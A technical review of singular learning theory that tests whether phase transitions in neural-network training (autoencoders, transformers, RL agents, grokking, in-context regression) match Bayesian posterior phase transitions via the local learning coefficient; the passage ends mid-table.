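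The endpoints of the runs are harder to reconcile with the strong version. For a network at the 5⁺-gon, n(t) would have to be a sample size at which the 5⁺-gon has more posterior mass than any other phase. According to the formula, the 5⁺-gon has more mass than the 5-gon only above n = 1,590. But the 6-gon, which has the same LLC as the 5⁺-gon and a lower loss, has more mass than the 5⁺-gon above about n = 200. The 5⁺-gon therefore doesn't have the most mass at any sample size. Changing β doesn't alter this, because these comparisons depend only on nβ.

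A network at the 5-gon has an effective sample size of at most about 650, although its dataset contains 1,000 examples. The ordinary posterior on a dataset of that size favours the 6-gon. So even after thousands of passes through the data, the network ends up in a phase that the posterior no longer favours.

The experiment therefore does not equate training steps with samples. Counting each pass over the fixed dataset as new data would not justify equating them either. nβ would then be 1,000 after the first epoch, and the posterior would already favour the 6-gon. But the featured run stayed in simpler phases for much longer than one epoch, since LLC estimates taken 30 epochs apart show separate plateaus.

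The test uses only the phases before and after each transition, not the step at which the transition happened. The hypothesis does not predict how long a network stays in a phase before a transition. Lakkapragada (2025) has since used the toy model of superposition and a network trained on modular arithmetic to test whether transition rates are related to free energy in the way that an Arrhenius law relates chemical reaction rates to activation energy.

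### How much does the hypothesis risk?

Transitions in training almost always lower the loss. So when the constants matter little, the only way to test the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis on a transition is to check whether the LLC goes up.

In this model, moving to a lower loss almost always raises the LLC. The 18 catalogued families of critical points all have different losses, which gives 153 possible moves from a higher loss to a lower one. With exact LLCs for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon and estimates for the rest, 151 of those moves raise the LLC. The move from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon leaves it unchanged, and one other lowers it from about 1.9 to 1.7, a difference well within the error of the estimates. A learner that moved at random to any critical point with a lower loss would therefore raise the LLC, and pass the test, almost every time.

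A network in this model improves mainly by representing more features, and each feature fixes more of its parameters, so the task's design makes better solutions more complex. Opposing staircases, in which loss falls in steps as complexity rises, would appear under SGD, the posterior, and nearly any other procedure that reduced the loss one feature at a time. They are therefore consistent with a preference for simplicity early in training but don't require one.

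Requiring the hypothesis to predict which transitions occur would be a stricter test. Several of the 151 permitted moves would lower the loss by more than the moves SGD made. For example, from four reproduced features, the posterior at large n would favour going straight to the 6-gon, but the observed runs went to the 5-gon first. In seven of the eight observed transitions, one feature changes from a constant average to a proper reproduction, and the features with zero output do not change. This pattern concerns which parameters receive a gradient, and the free energy formula contains no gradients.

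A model with many solutions that are both simpler and more accurate than others would be a stricter test, because SGD could then often lower the loss and the LLC together. Large networks may allow this, and researchers have since measured the LLC in transformers during training. The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* predicts that training goes from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

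## Complexity measured over training in transformers and reinforcement learning

The autoencoder had only 18 parameters, so Chen and colleagues could sample its posterior as well as train it. Exploring the whole posterior of a much larger network is impractical, so researchers measure only the training run. They estimate the LLC at many checkpoints and infer from the curve how the posterior might have behaved. They have done this for two small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), an agent that learns from rewards, and networks that learn modular addition.

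### Five stages in each of two transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3.4 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of text. They also trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on small regression problems. Each problem is a sequence of eight pairs of an input x and an output y, related by a hidden linear rule plus noise. The rule changes between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from examples in its input while its weights stay the same.

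Both models trained in a single pass. Hoogland and colleagues divided the runs into stages by smoothing the LLC curve, calculating its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placing a boundary wherever the slope was at or near zero. A stage is therefore a period of change between two LLC plateaus, so it corresponds to a transition in the autoencoder, not to a phase.

| Stage | Training steps | What changes |
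|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue patterns from earlier in the text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No notable change found |
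| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model learns to predict zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | It improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No notable change found |

An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. The heads that form in LM3 and LM4 work together as an "induction circuit". When a token appears for the second time, the circuit finds its first appearance and predicts the token that came next there. A model with this circuit can complete an unusual surname that has already occurred once in the text.

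Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. All five language models went through stages LM1 to LM4, though the last stage split further in three of them. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. The exact stage boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for a "nearly zero" slope, but once these are fixed, an algorithm can find the boundaries without human judgment.

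The match between stages and abilities is less conclusive. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide the runs into stages, then searched each stage for changes in behaviour or structure. With enough measures, such a search could find a change in almost any interval. It found none in LM5 and LR5, however, which suggests that it was not guaranteed to find one. The LLC also revealed stage boundaries that are not clearly visible in the language model's loss. In the regression model, two standard measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries.

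### Stages in which the LLC falls

The estimated LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. During LR3 and LR4, the regression model also keeps improving on typical sequences, so it becomes simpler and more accurate at the same time.

The usual Bayesian transition, from a simple phase A to an accurate phase B, cannot explain this. If B has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, and the constants are equal, the posterior never favours A, so there is no critical sample size.

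The hypothesis could still hold if the constants differ by a large amount. Suppose that A and B have equal losses, B's LLC is lower by 1, and B's constant is higher by 10, perhaps because its weights have lower prior density. The posterior would then put more probability on A until n reaches e^10, or about 22,000, and more on B after that. In the autoencoder, the prior contributed a difference of only 2.75 between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, which would put the transition in this example at n = 16.

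Hoogland and colleagues describe a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem. The theory of deep linear networks doesn't explain them, since it also predicts that complexity rises during training. They have a partial explanation for the regression model. Before the final output, this transformer multiplies each of its 64 internal coordinates by a learned weight. Many of these weights shrink towards zero during LR3 and LR4, so the parameters that act on those coordinates stop affecting the output. Each such parameter can lower the LLC by up to 1/2. However, the argument requires the weights to reach exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that it explains the whole decline. They trained this model without weight decay, so nothing in the training objective explicitly rewarded small weights.

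The learning rate may have contributed to the fall in the regression model's LLC. The learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell, so it was rising throughout LR3 and for most of LR4. If gradient noise acts as a temperature, a rising learning rate lowers nβ and pushes the network towards simpler solutions. Training the same model at a constant learning rate would test this. The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the language model's was constant and its LLC still fell in LM3.

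The estimates are also uncertain, because a partly trained network is usually not at a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly enough towards the current parameters, but they regard the reason for this stability as another open problem. They speculate that the sampler may be measuring the LLC of some function other than the population loss.

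### A posterior over policies

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent receives rewards instead of correct answers. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward in an episode, and the regret G(w) of a policy with parameters w is the best achievable average return minus the policy's average return.

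Rewards are not probabilities, so Bayes' rule does not apply to them directly. The paper borrows a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^{−cost}, and uses regret as the cost. This gives a generalised posterior,

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w))

where n is the number of recorded episodes and G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret from those episodes. Most of the episodes come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each episode by its probability under the policy w, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The unknown probabilities of the environment cancel in this ratio.

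The theorem states that the free energy of a region around a local minimum w_0 is

F_n = n G_n(w_0) + λ log n + terms that grow more slowly than log n

The posterior can therefore switch from a simple policy with high regret to a complex one with low regret at a critical number of episodes. The theorem requires the variance condition at local minima and also that no possible episode has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting point. This second condition holds in a deterministic environment if the model can represent an optimal policy. A game of chance would violate it, since a lucky player can beat the best expected return.

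The critical number also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles all the regrets and roughly halves the critical number of episodes, although the best policy stays the same. The loss in supervised learning can't be rescaled this way, because it is a log-probability.

The theorem is not about SGD, and the paper connects the two by analogy. After S steps with batches of B episodes, BS episodes have influenced the agent, so BS takes the place of n. The paper says that the precise relationship is still unknown, but it predicts from the analogy that regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC should rise at each drop.

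### An agent that learns to find cheese

The test used a game in which a mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid to find cheese. The return is 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese on its first move, and each further move multiplies it by a discount rate γ. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. A convolutional network trained with a basic policy-gradient method chose the moves. The game has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

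The agent typically passed through three phases. The next table gives the average LLC estimates from 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The regrets follow from the rules of the game, ignoring the time limit on episodes.

| Phase | Policy | Regret | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
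| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 329 (85) |

Both predictions held. Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and dropped between phases, while the estimated LLC rose sharply. The researchers chose these values of α and γ because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions.

The size of the rise is hard to interpret because the estimates reflect more than the immediate surroundings of each solution. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means the sampled policies averaged about 0.33 more regret than the trained agent. They were nearly as bad as the policies in phase 2, even though the sampler was supposed to stay near an optimal policy.

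An accurate policy also has more return to lose. The average return is about 0.86 in phase 3 but only 0.35 in phase 1, so the same relative loss of return gives a higher LLC estimate in phase 3. This explains only part of the rise, because the relative loss also grew. The sampler's small changes to the parameters reduced the agent's return by about 8% in phase 1, 26% in phase 2 and 38% in phase 3.

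Within phase 3, the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. The agent was apparently finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This would not be a Bayesian transition, because when a phase contains equally good solutions with different LLCs, the lowest LLC determines the leading complexity penalty for the whole phase. At large n, the posterior would already concentrate near the simplest representation, which SGD reaches only after a long drift.

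### The order and timing of the agent's transitions

The numbers in the table also allow a rough test of the strong version of the hypothesis, in which training time corresponds to an increasing effective sample size. Going from phase 1 to phase 2 raises the LLC by 98 and lowers regret by 0.14. By the free energy formula with equal constants, this transition has a critical size of about 6,100 episodes. Going from phase 2 to phase 3 raises the LLC by 203 and lowers regret by 0.37, which gives a critical size of about 4,600 episodes.

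Each transition has a Bayesian antecedent, but as the sample size grows, phase 3 overtakes phase 2 in posterior mass before phase 2 overtakes phase 1. Phase 2 therefore never holds the most posterior mass, and the posterior would go directly from phase 1 to phase 3. Most agents at this setting spent a long time in phase 2, and no effective sample size could describe them during that time.

This result is tentative because the LLC estimates are rough. If the true LLC of phase 3 were above about 390, the order would be correct, and the sampler could easily have underestimated it by that much. Still, finding the problem requires comparing how much complexity each transition adds relative to the regret it removes, because a plot of regret falling and the LLC rising does not show it.

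The researchers also recorded when the agent entered phase 2 for twelve combinations of α and γ. Where phase 2 occurred, a simple formula predicted the number of steps from phase 1 to within about 9%:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the transition from about 850 steps to about 1,060, whereas the free energy formula predicts an earlier transition. Phase 2 earns about 0.07 more than phase 1 when the cheese is in the corner, but about 0.19 more when it is in a random cell, because a mouse in phase 1 often walks past the cheese. Raising α therefore widens the difference in regret from about 0.12 to 0.15. If the LLCs and constants stay the same, the critical number of episodes should fall by about a quarter.

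Raising γ causes a delay in both cases, but by very different amounts. At α = 0.4, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 increases the number of training steps from about 600 to 1,600, while the critical number of episodes rises by only about a quarter. A higher α makes the agent enter phase 2 later but lowers the critical number of episodes, so no single increasing function n(t) could convert training steps into sample size across all the settings. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is consistent with these results only because it doesn't specify how long a transition takes. The mismatch could also arise because Δλ changes with α, which can't be ruled out because the researchers reported average LLCs for each phase at only one setting.

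### Grokking on a fixed dataset

Grokking looks like a natural candidate for a phase transition, because a network that fitted its training data long ago suddenly begins to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies it in a two-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 53. The network trained on a fixed 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs for up to 100,000 epochs.

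Across 100 random seeds, the network fitted the training sums almost immediately but at first did poorly on unseen sums. The LLC, estimated from the training data alone, rose and then fell as accuracy on the unseen sums improved. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with similar training loss and lower complexity. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the total curvature of the loss began to rise, so the two do not measure the same property.

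Only the training time t varied within each run. Cullen and colleagues explicitly decline to equate training time with sample size. They use the free energy to rank the solutions, and they treat the dynamics of SGD as determining when the network moves from one to the other.

On this reading, grokking is evidence against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If both solutions fit the training data equally well and the constants are similar, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC from the start, and raising β would strengthen that preference. The network starts in a region the posterior does not favour and takes many epochs to leave it. The delay is the time SGD takes to find the better region, and nothing in the free energy formula corresponds to it.

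A separate transition might still occur as n grows. A network that memorises sums has to store more of them as the dataset grows, while the rule for addition stays the same, so memorising could be the simpler solution when there are very few examples. Testing this would require training on different numbers of sums and comparing the complexity of the two solutions at each n.

The evidence that the generalising solution is simpler comes from the measured curves, not from the LLC formulas that Cullen and colleagues also derived. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give an LLC of 80,896 for a typical generalising solution and at most 27,136 for a memorising one, which would make the generalising solution more complex. But the two values are not directly comparable. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, so it leaves out any increase in loss from changing that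 layer. The generalising formula assumes that all 1,024 neurons make distinct contributions. If 343 or fewer did, its value would fall below the upper bound for memorising.

The measured values are also difficult to compare with the formulas. When Cullen and colleagues changed the sampler's settings, the LLC estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude, so the researchers kept the settings fixed and relied on changes within a run. The estimates consistently fell during grokking, but their absolute values are not reliable enough to calculate a critical sample size.

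### A sampler that stays near one solution

These experiments show that loss or regret and the LLC can change together in recognisable stages that recur across random seeds, and that the LLC does not always rise. None of them shows that a posterior at some sample size would favour the solution the network found.

The sampler stays near the network's parameters, so it can measure how quickly performance worsens around them but not how much posterior mass lies elsewhere. Its nβ also did not change with training time, staying at about 22 for every checkpoint of the language model and 30 in the grokking experiments.

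In the autoencoder, for example, the loss can fall and the LLC can rise at each step of a run that ends at the 5⁺-gon, even though the free energy formula implies that the 5⁺-gon never has the most posterior mass.

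## Bayesian models fitted to the timing of training transitions

LLC estimates taken during training do not determine the sample size at which a posterior would switch from one solution to another. Transformers trained on a fixed set of related tasks offer a better chance of finding it, because both solutions have exact formulas and the number of tasks affects when the network switches. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free energy formula to predict how the switch depends on the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) goes further by fitting an explicit effective sample size to training runs.

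### A general predictor and a memorising predictor

Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters on in-context regression problems like those of Hoogland and colleagues, with 16 input–output pairs in each sequence. Each input is a list of eight numbers. A task is a hidden list of eight weights for those numbers, and the noise in the outputs has variance 0.125. The researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian before training, and every sequence uses one of them. Each sequence is new, so training is single-pass even though the tasks recur.

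Ridge regression on the earlier pairs in the sequence predicts equally well for training tasks and new ones. The memorising predictor instead stores the M training tasks, weights each one by how well it fits the earlier pairs, and averages their predictions. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, but on a new task it averages predictions from the wrong tasks. When M is very large, the stored tasks cover the task space so densely that the two methods give nearly the same predictions.

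Both predictors are Bayesian. Ridge regression corresponds to a Gaussian prior over tasks, and the memorising predictor to a prior that allows only the M stored tasks. Both condition on the earlier pairs in one sequence. The posterior in the free energy formula is instead over the network's parameters and is conditioned on the training sequences.

### Three predicted paths

As M grows, the memorising predictor loses most of its advantage in loss but has more tasks to store. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected the trade-off between loss and LLC to produce three kinds of training run:

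| Memorising solution compared with ridge | Predicted path | Number of tasks M where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorising | 1 to 4 |
| Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge first, then memorising | 16 to 128 |
| Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge until the end of training | 362 and above |

They followed each run for 150,000 steps by measuring the loss on new tasks, which falls as the network approaches ridge and rises again as it memorises. Networks trained on 6 or 8 tasks moved only part of the way towards ridge before memorising, and those trained on 182 or 256 finished between the two solutions. For the numbers of tasks in between, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum later when there were more tasks, at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 3,180 with 32, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Three smaller transformers behaved similarly.

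The LLC provides a partial check on the explanation. For the networks that ended up memorising, the estimate at the end of training rose with M, passing the estimate for ridge at about the number of tasks where the detour through ridge began, but it levelled off above 32 tasks. If each stored task fixed eight more parameters, the LLC should have kept rising by 4 per task, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks memorised their tasks incompletely. With 362 tasks or more, no network memorised, so nobody could measure the "much higher" LLC that the third prediction requires.

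If the LLC really is flat above 32 tasks, the shrinking loss gap is the only term in the formula that can explain why networks with 128 tasks switch so much later. But a smaller loss gap also tends to mean a weaker gradient towards memorising, so gradient descent with no bias towards simplicity could produce the same delay.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. In some runs with relatively few tasks, the estimate jumped at about the step where the network began to move away from ridge regression, as a Bayesian transition would require. With more tasks, the jump was weaker or absent, possibly because the LLC of every network was falling at that stage for other reasons.

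### Comparing the switch with the number of samples

Carroll and colleagues used the formula only for qualitative predictions, but we can roughly estimate how many sequences the posterior would need with 32 tasks. After four pairs, ridge regression has determined only about half of the eight-number task, so its squared error is about 4. Four pairs are nearly always enough to identify one of the 32 stored tasks, so the memorising predictor has little error beyond the noise. Averaged over all 16 positions, the difference in loss between the two predictors is roughly 1.5.

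The LLC sampler used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 240 would mean that sampling had raised the average loss by 8, to at least the loss of a network that always outputs zero. If the memorising solution's LLC really were 240 higher than ridge's, and the constants were equal, the posterior would switch when n / log n equals 160, at about 1,130 sequences. The network had trained on 3.3 million sequences by step 3,180, when it began to leave ridge.

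Delaying the Bayesian transition to 3.3 million sequences would require an LLC difference of more than 300,000, or a similarly large effect from the constants. That is hard to believe, since 32 tasks can be specified with only 256 numbers. As in the single-index models, the number of examples consumed seems to vastly overstate the effective sample size.

The changing learning rate makes any conversion from steps to samples harder to interpret. It rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, so every switch with 16 to 128 tasks began while it was rising. From step 2,570 to step 14,700, the step count grew 5.7-fold, while the running sum of the learning rates grew about 33-fold. A function n(t) fitted to the step count would therefore have a very different shape from one fitted to that sum.

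### Why some networks never memorise

In the free energy formula, the more accurate solution eventually wins. The memorising predictor has a lower loss for every finite M, so every network should memorise if training time keeps adding to n. The networks with 362 tasks or more did not. Carroll and colleagues considered four explanations:

- The network may lack the capacity to store so many tasks. Smaller networks did stop memorising at slightly lower values of M. But 256 tasks amount to 2,048 numbers, which is little for a network with 2.65 million parameters.
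- Training may have been too short. With 256 tasks, however, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 29,700, and the remaining 120,000 steps took the network only part of the way to memorising.
- Steps may not contribute equally to the effective sample size. The end of memorising roughly coincides with a fall in the LLC across all the runs. In the similar network of Hoogland and colleagues, many weights shrank towards zero during such a fall, which could make later changes difficult.
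- SGD may follow a principle that merely resembles Bayesian inference.

Under the third explanation, the strong version of the hypothesis would still hold, but n(t) would level off. Ollivier's filter with a constant learning rate behaves this way, because it discounts old examples as fast as it adds new ones. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, though, the only evidence for a limit on n(t) is the failure that the limit would explain. Measuring the limit in one set of runs and using it to predict the results of another would be a better test.

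### An effective sample size fitted to training runs

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts the network's outputs at each step. They applied it to the regression problem and two others. In one, a sequence consists of balls drawn from one of M urns, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. In the other, the network labels a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. Both of these new problems have a memorising predictor and a general one. With the urns, the general predictor estimates the probability of each type of ball by counting the balls of each type drawn so far and adding one to each count.

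The formula gives the log-odds of the memorising predictor after t training steps:

log-odds = γ t^{1−α} × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

The loss gap is the general predictor's loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed a program for each predictor, together with any stored tasks, and recorded the compressed size K in bits. The complexity gap is the difference between the two values of K^b, multiplied by log 2. The network's output should be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by the predictors' probabilities. At log-odds of 0 the weights are equal, and at 2 the memorising predictor has 88% of the weight.

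In this formula the effective sample size is explicit:

n(t) = γ t^{1−α}

The exponent comes from assuming that loss falls towards its final value as t^{−α}. Adding up this excess loss over t steps gives a total proportional to t^{1−α}. Wurgaft and colleagues divide the total by a predictor's average loss to get the number of samples an ideal Bayesian learner would need.

This derivation does not quite justify the formula. The two predictors have different average losses, so they should have different values of γ. But separate values would cancel the loss in each predictor's score, and the log-odds would no longer change with training. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fit a single γ for both predictors to the data. The formula is better understood as a proposal for n(t) than as a consequence of their assumptions.

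They fitted α, b and γ to the outputs of 11 runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, using 80% of the combinations of training step and number of tasks and keeping the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 sets of runs with different context lengths, task dimensions and network widths. The fits had an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and 92% agreement for classification. The probabilities from the formula also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a measure of how close the network was to each predictor.

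This is the best support so far for the strong version in trained neural networks, because one function fits 11 runs that switch at very different times or not at all. However, the held-out conditions come from the same grid of steps and task numbers, and the three parameters depend on the task and the network. Nobody has yet calculated γ and α from the batch size and learning rate and used them to predict a new set of runs.

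The formula does not cover the earliest part of training, before the network behaves like a mixture of the two predictors, since at t = 0 it would favour the general predictor even though the network has learned nothing. In three classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues also had to multiply the size of the general predictor's program by five, because the compressed size did not reflect how easily the network memorised a few items.

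### What an exponent below one means

When Wurgaft and colleagues removed α, making n(t) proportional to t, the formula predicted that networks would memorise much too soon. With an exponent 1 − α below one, later steps add less to the effective sample size than earlier ones. If α were 0.5, a hundred times as many steps would increase the effective sample size only tenfold. Every batch contained new sequences, so the number of examples seen would still grow a hundredfold, and the fraction the network effectively used would fall tenfold.

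A falling value per step is compatible with the strong version, which requires only that n(t) increase. It also resembles the power laws in linear models, but the resemblance could be accidental because Wurgaft and colleagues derive their exponent from an assumed learning curve rather than from properties of the data.

The exponent also affects when the network switches. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

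t* = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^{1/(1−α)}

If α were 0.5, tripling the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap would multiply the switching time by nine. The switching time should therefore grow faster than linearly with this ratio. In the urn experiments, it grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues predicted. To observe the switch with more tasks, they trained one network for 2 million steps with 256 urns and another for 10 million steps with 512. Both networks switched later than the formula predicted.

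Singular learning theory predicts a slight effect of this kind even if n is proportional to t, because its complexity penalty grows with log n. Suppose the ratio of the LLC difference to the loss difference rises by a factor of 100, from 100 to 10,000. The critical sample size then rises by a factor of 180, from about 650 to 117,000. Fitting a power law to those two points would give α of about 0.11. The logarithm could therefore account for part of a fitted α, but not for all of a large one.

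The learning rate also affected how well the formula fitted. At a constant rate, some networks seemed to settle at a fixed mixture of the two predictors, whereas the formula predicts that they should keep moving towards the memorising one. If the weight stopped at 70%, for example, the log-odds would stop at 0.85 and n(t) would stop growing. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the predicted path, as expected if gradient noise acted as a temperature or if a constant learning rate made the network forget. But the benefit faded in longer runs, and in one regression experiment it appeared with 500 steps of warmup but not with 5,000.

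These plateaus also bear on whether networks trained on many tasks would eventually memorise them. Raventós and colleagues, who introduced the regression problem in 2023, concluded that above a certain number of tasks a network only gets closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approached both predictors, and approached the memorising one faster. They think memorising may just take much longer, but it might still never happen if n(t) levels off.

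### Two predictors are not two phases

Wurgaft and colleagues use a posterior over two given functions, rather than over millions of parameters as in singular learning theory. They mention the set of parameters that implement each predictor in their derivation, but they base its prior probability on the size of a computer program and don't measure its volume. Watanabe's penalty λ log n grows as the posterior narrows around a solution. There is no such term for a set of parameters that implement a predictor exactly, so the complexity gap in the fitted formula stays fixed during training.

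The program size also differs from the LLC in that it is the same for every network, while the LLC depends on the architecture. Storing 256 urns with eight probabilities each could take about 65,000 bits at 32 bits per number. Used directly, this size would set the odds against memorising at 2^65,000 to 1. Raising 65,000 to the power b, with b at 0.2, would reduce it to about 9. Wurgaft and colleagues found that b fell as the network got wider, so b has to account for everything about the architecture that the program size leaves out.

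The meaning of a 50% weight also differs. If two separate phases held equal posterior mass, a network drawn at random from the posterior would almost always be in one phase or the other, and only the average over many networks would be a mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues observed mixtures in the outputs of single networks, so such a network may be at a point in parameter space that belongs to neither phase.

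The fit therefore shows that a network's behaviour can move between two known functions on a schedule described by one n(t), but not that the parameters around either function ever held most of the posterior mass. Carroll and colleagues address that question more directly by measuring the LLC, but they do not predict quantitatively when the switch happens. A study combining the two approaches would estimate the loss and LLC of both solutions for several values of M, calculate the critical sample sizes, and check whether an n(t) fitted to half of the networks predicted when the others switched.

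### Memorising without competing solutions

The same path through ridge occurs in a model with no competing phases. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the regression problem with kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features. The fit can be read as the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior over functions, so the posterior has a single peak. The variable in their theory is the actual number of training sequences, n.

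As n grows, kernel regression learns the memorising predictor starting with the simplest polynomials in the data. It first learns the average of the training tasks, then a third-degree term that multiplies inputs by outputs, which is approximately what ridge regression does when the sequence is long. It learns the higher-degree terms later. These depend on further statistics of the task set, such as its skewness and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so a learner that has not yet reached the higher-degree terms behaves as if the tasks came from a Gaussian. On this account, a network that uses ridge regression has not finished learning to memorise.

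Turnbull and Simon also trained networks with fixed random features by single-pass SGD. The loss on new tasks fell after about 100,000 to a million sequences and started to rise after about 10 million, which is the order the theory predicts. Training time does stand in for sample size here, but the reason is that both learners pick up the same components in the same order, as in the linear models. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in another simple model, even under gradient flow, which has no gradient noise. The test loss rises again with 10 tasks but falls throughout with 100.

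To see whether their account applies to ordinary networks, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in their kurtosis. All the networks first approached ridge. Networks trained on ordinary Gaussian tasks started to memorise earliest, those trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis started later, and those trained on tasks with no kurtosis kept generalising until the end of training.

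A formula based on program size does not easily explain this result. In the sets with reduced kurtosis, half of the tasks were the negatives of the other half, so the whole set should have been easier to compress. If the loss gap was similar, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would predict earlier memorising, but memorising came later. The LLC might explain the delay, because it depends on what is hard for the network to represent, but Turnbull and Simon did not measure it.

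### A race between circuits

In another experiment, changing only the speed of learning changed which solution the network reached first. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, in which each state's probability depends only on the previous state. The network starts by predicting from how often each state has appeared. It then memorises the chains if there are fewer than about 94. With more chains, it develops an induction circuit that also works for new chains, as the language model of Hoogland and colleagues developed an induction circuit.

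Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction circuit by reducing one part of the gradient, without changing the network's outputs or loss. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the circuit to form. With 150 chains, for example, an ordinary network should form the circuit first, while one with the reduced gradient should go straight to memorising. The posterior is the same for both networks, because it depends on the loss and the prior. A different n(t) could slow one network's progress through the posterior's sequence of phases but could not make that network skip a phase, so at least one of the two must depart from the Bayesian sequence.

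Chance can have the same effect. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some networks formed the induction circuit early, while others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. They explain both results as a race in which the circuit that predicts better early on receives more of the gradient and suppresses the other, even if the other would eventually have been more accurate.

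Networks that do form the circuit can still memorise later. The time this takes grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit near 7,000 to the network's capacity to store chains. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such limit, and its switching time becomes infinite only when memorising stops lowering the loss. Training the same network with more capacity to store chains would help distinguish the two explanations, because a capacity limit should then rise.

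## Why no theorem links a training run to a sequence of posterior phases

Gibson and colleagues weakened one part of a network's gradient, which changed which circuit formed first. The loss and the prior stayed the same, so the posterior did too. A theorem that derives the course of a training run from the posterior has to exclude cases like this, so it needs assumptions about the optimizer as well as the loss. The other obstacles are fairly specific, and some look easier to remove than others.

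### What the theorem would have to say

A theorem for the strong version would start from a model, a dataset, a prior, an optimizer and a distribution of initial parameters. It would define an increasing function n(t) from quantities known before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the initial weights. Its conclusion would be that, with high probability, the network at step t is in the phase with the lowest free energy at sample size n(t), except during short periods around each transition.

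A theorem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis would need to show only that whenever a run passes from phase A to phase B, the free energies of A and B cross at some sample size. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of crossing. In a local transition, A and B swap places in the ranking of phases by posterior mass, possibly far down the list. In a global transition, A holds more mass than any other phase before the swap, and B does afterwards. The strong version of the hypothesis requires global transitions, but the hypothesis itself requires only local ones, so a run could satisfy it while moving among phases that hold a negligible share of the posterior at every sample size.

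### A run has to cross the space between phases

The free energy of a phase is an integral over that phase alone, so it does not depend on which phases are neighbours. The posterior can therefore make transitions that SGD does not, such as the autoencoder's move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

A run can also make a transition that the posterior never makes. Take three phases with equal constants:

| Phase | Loss | LLC |
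|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | 0.09 | 6 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 |

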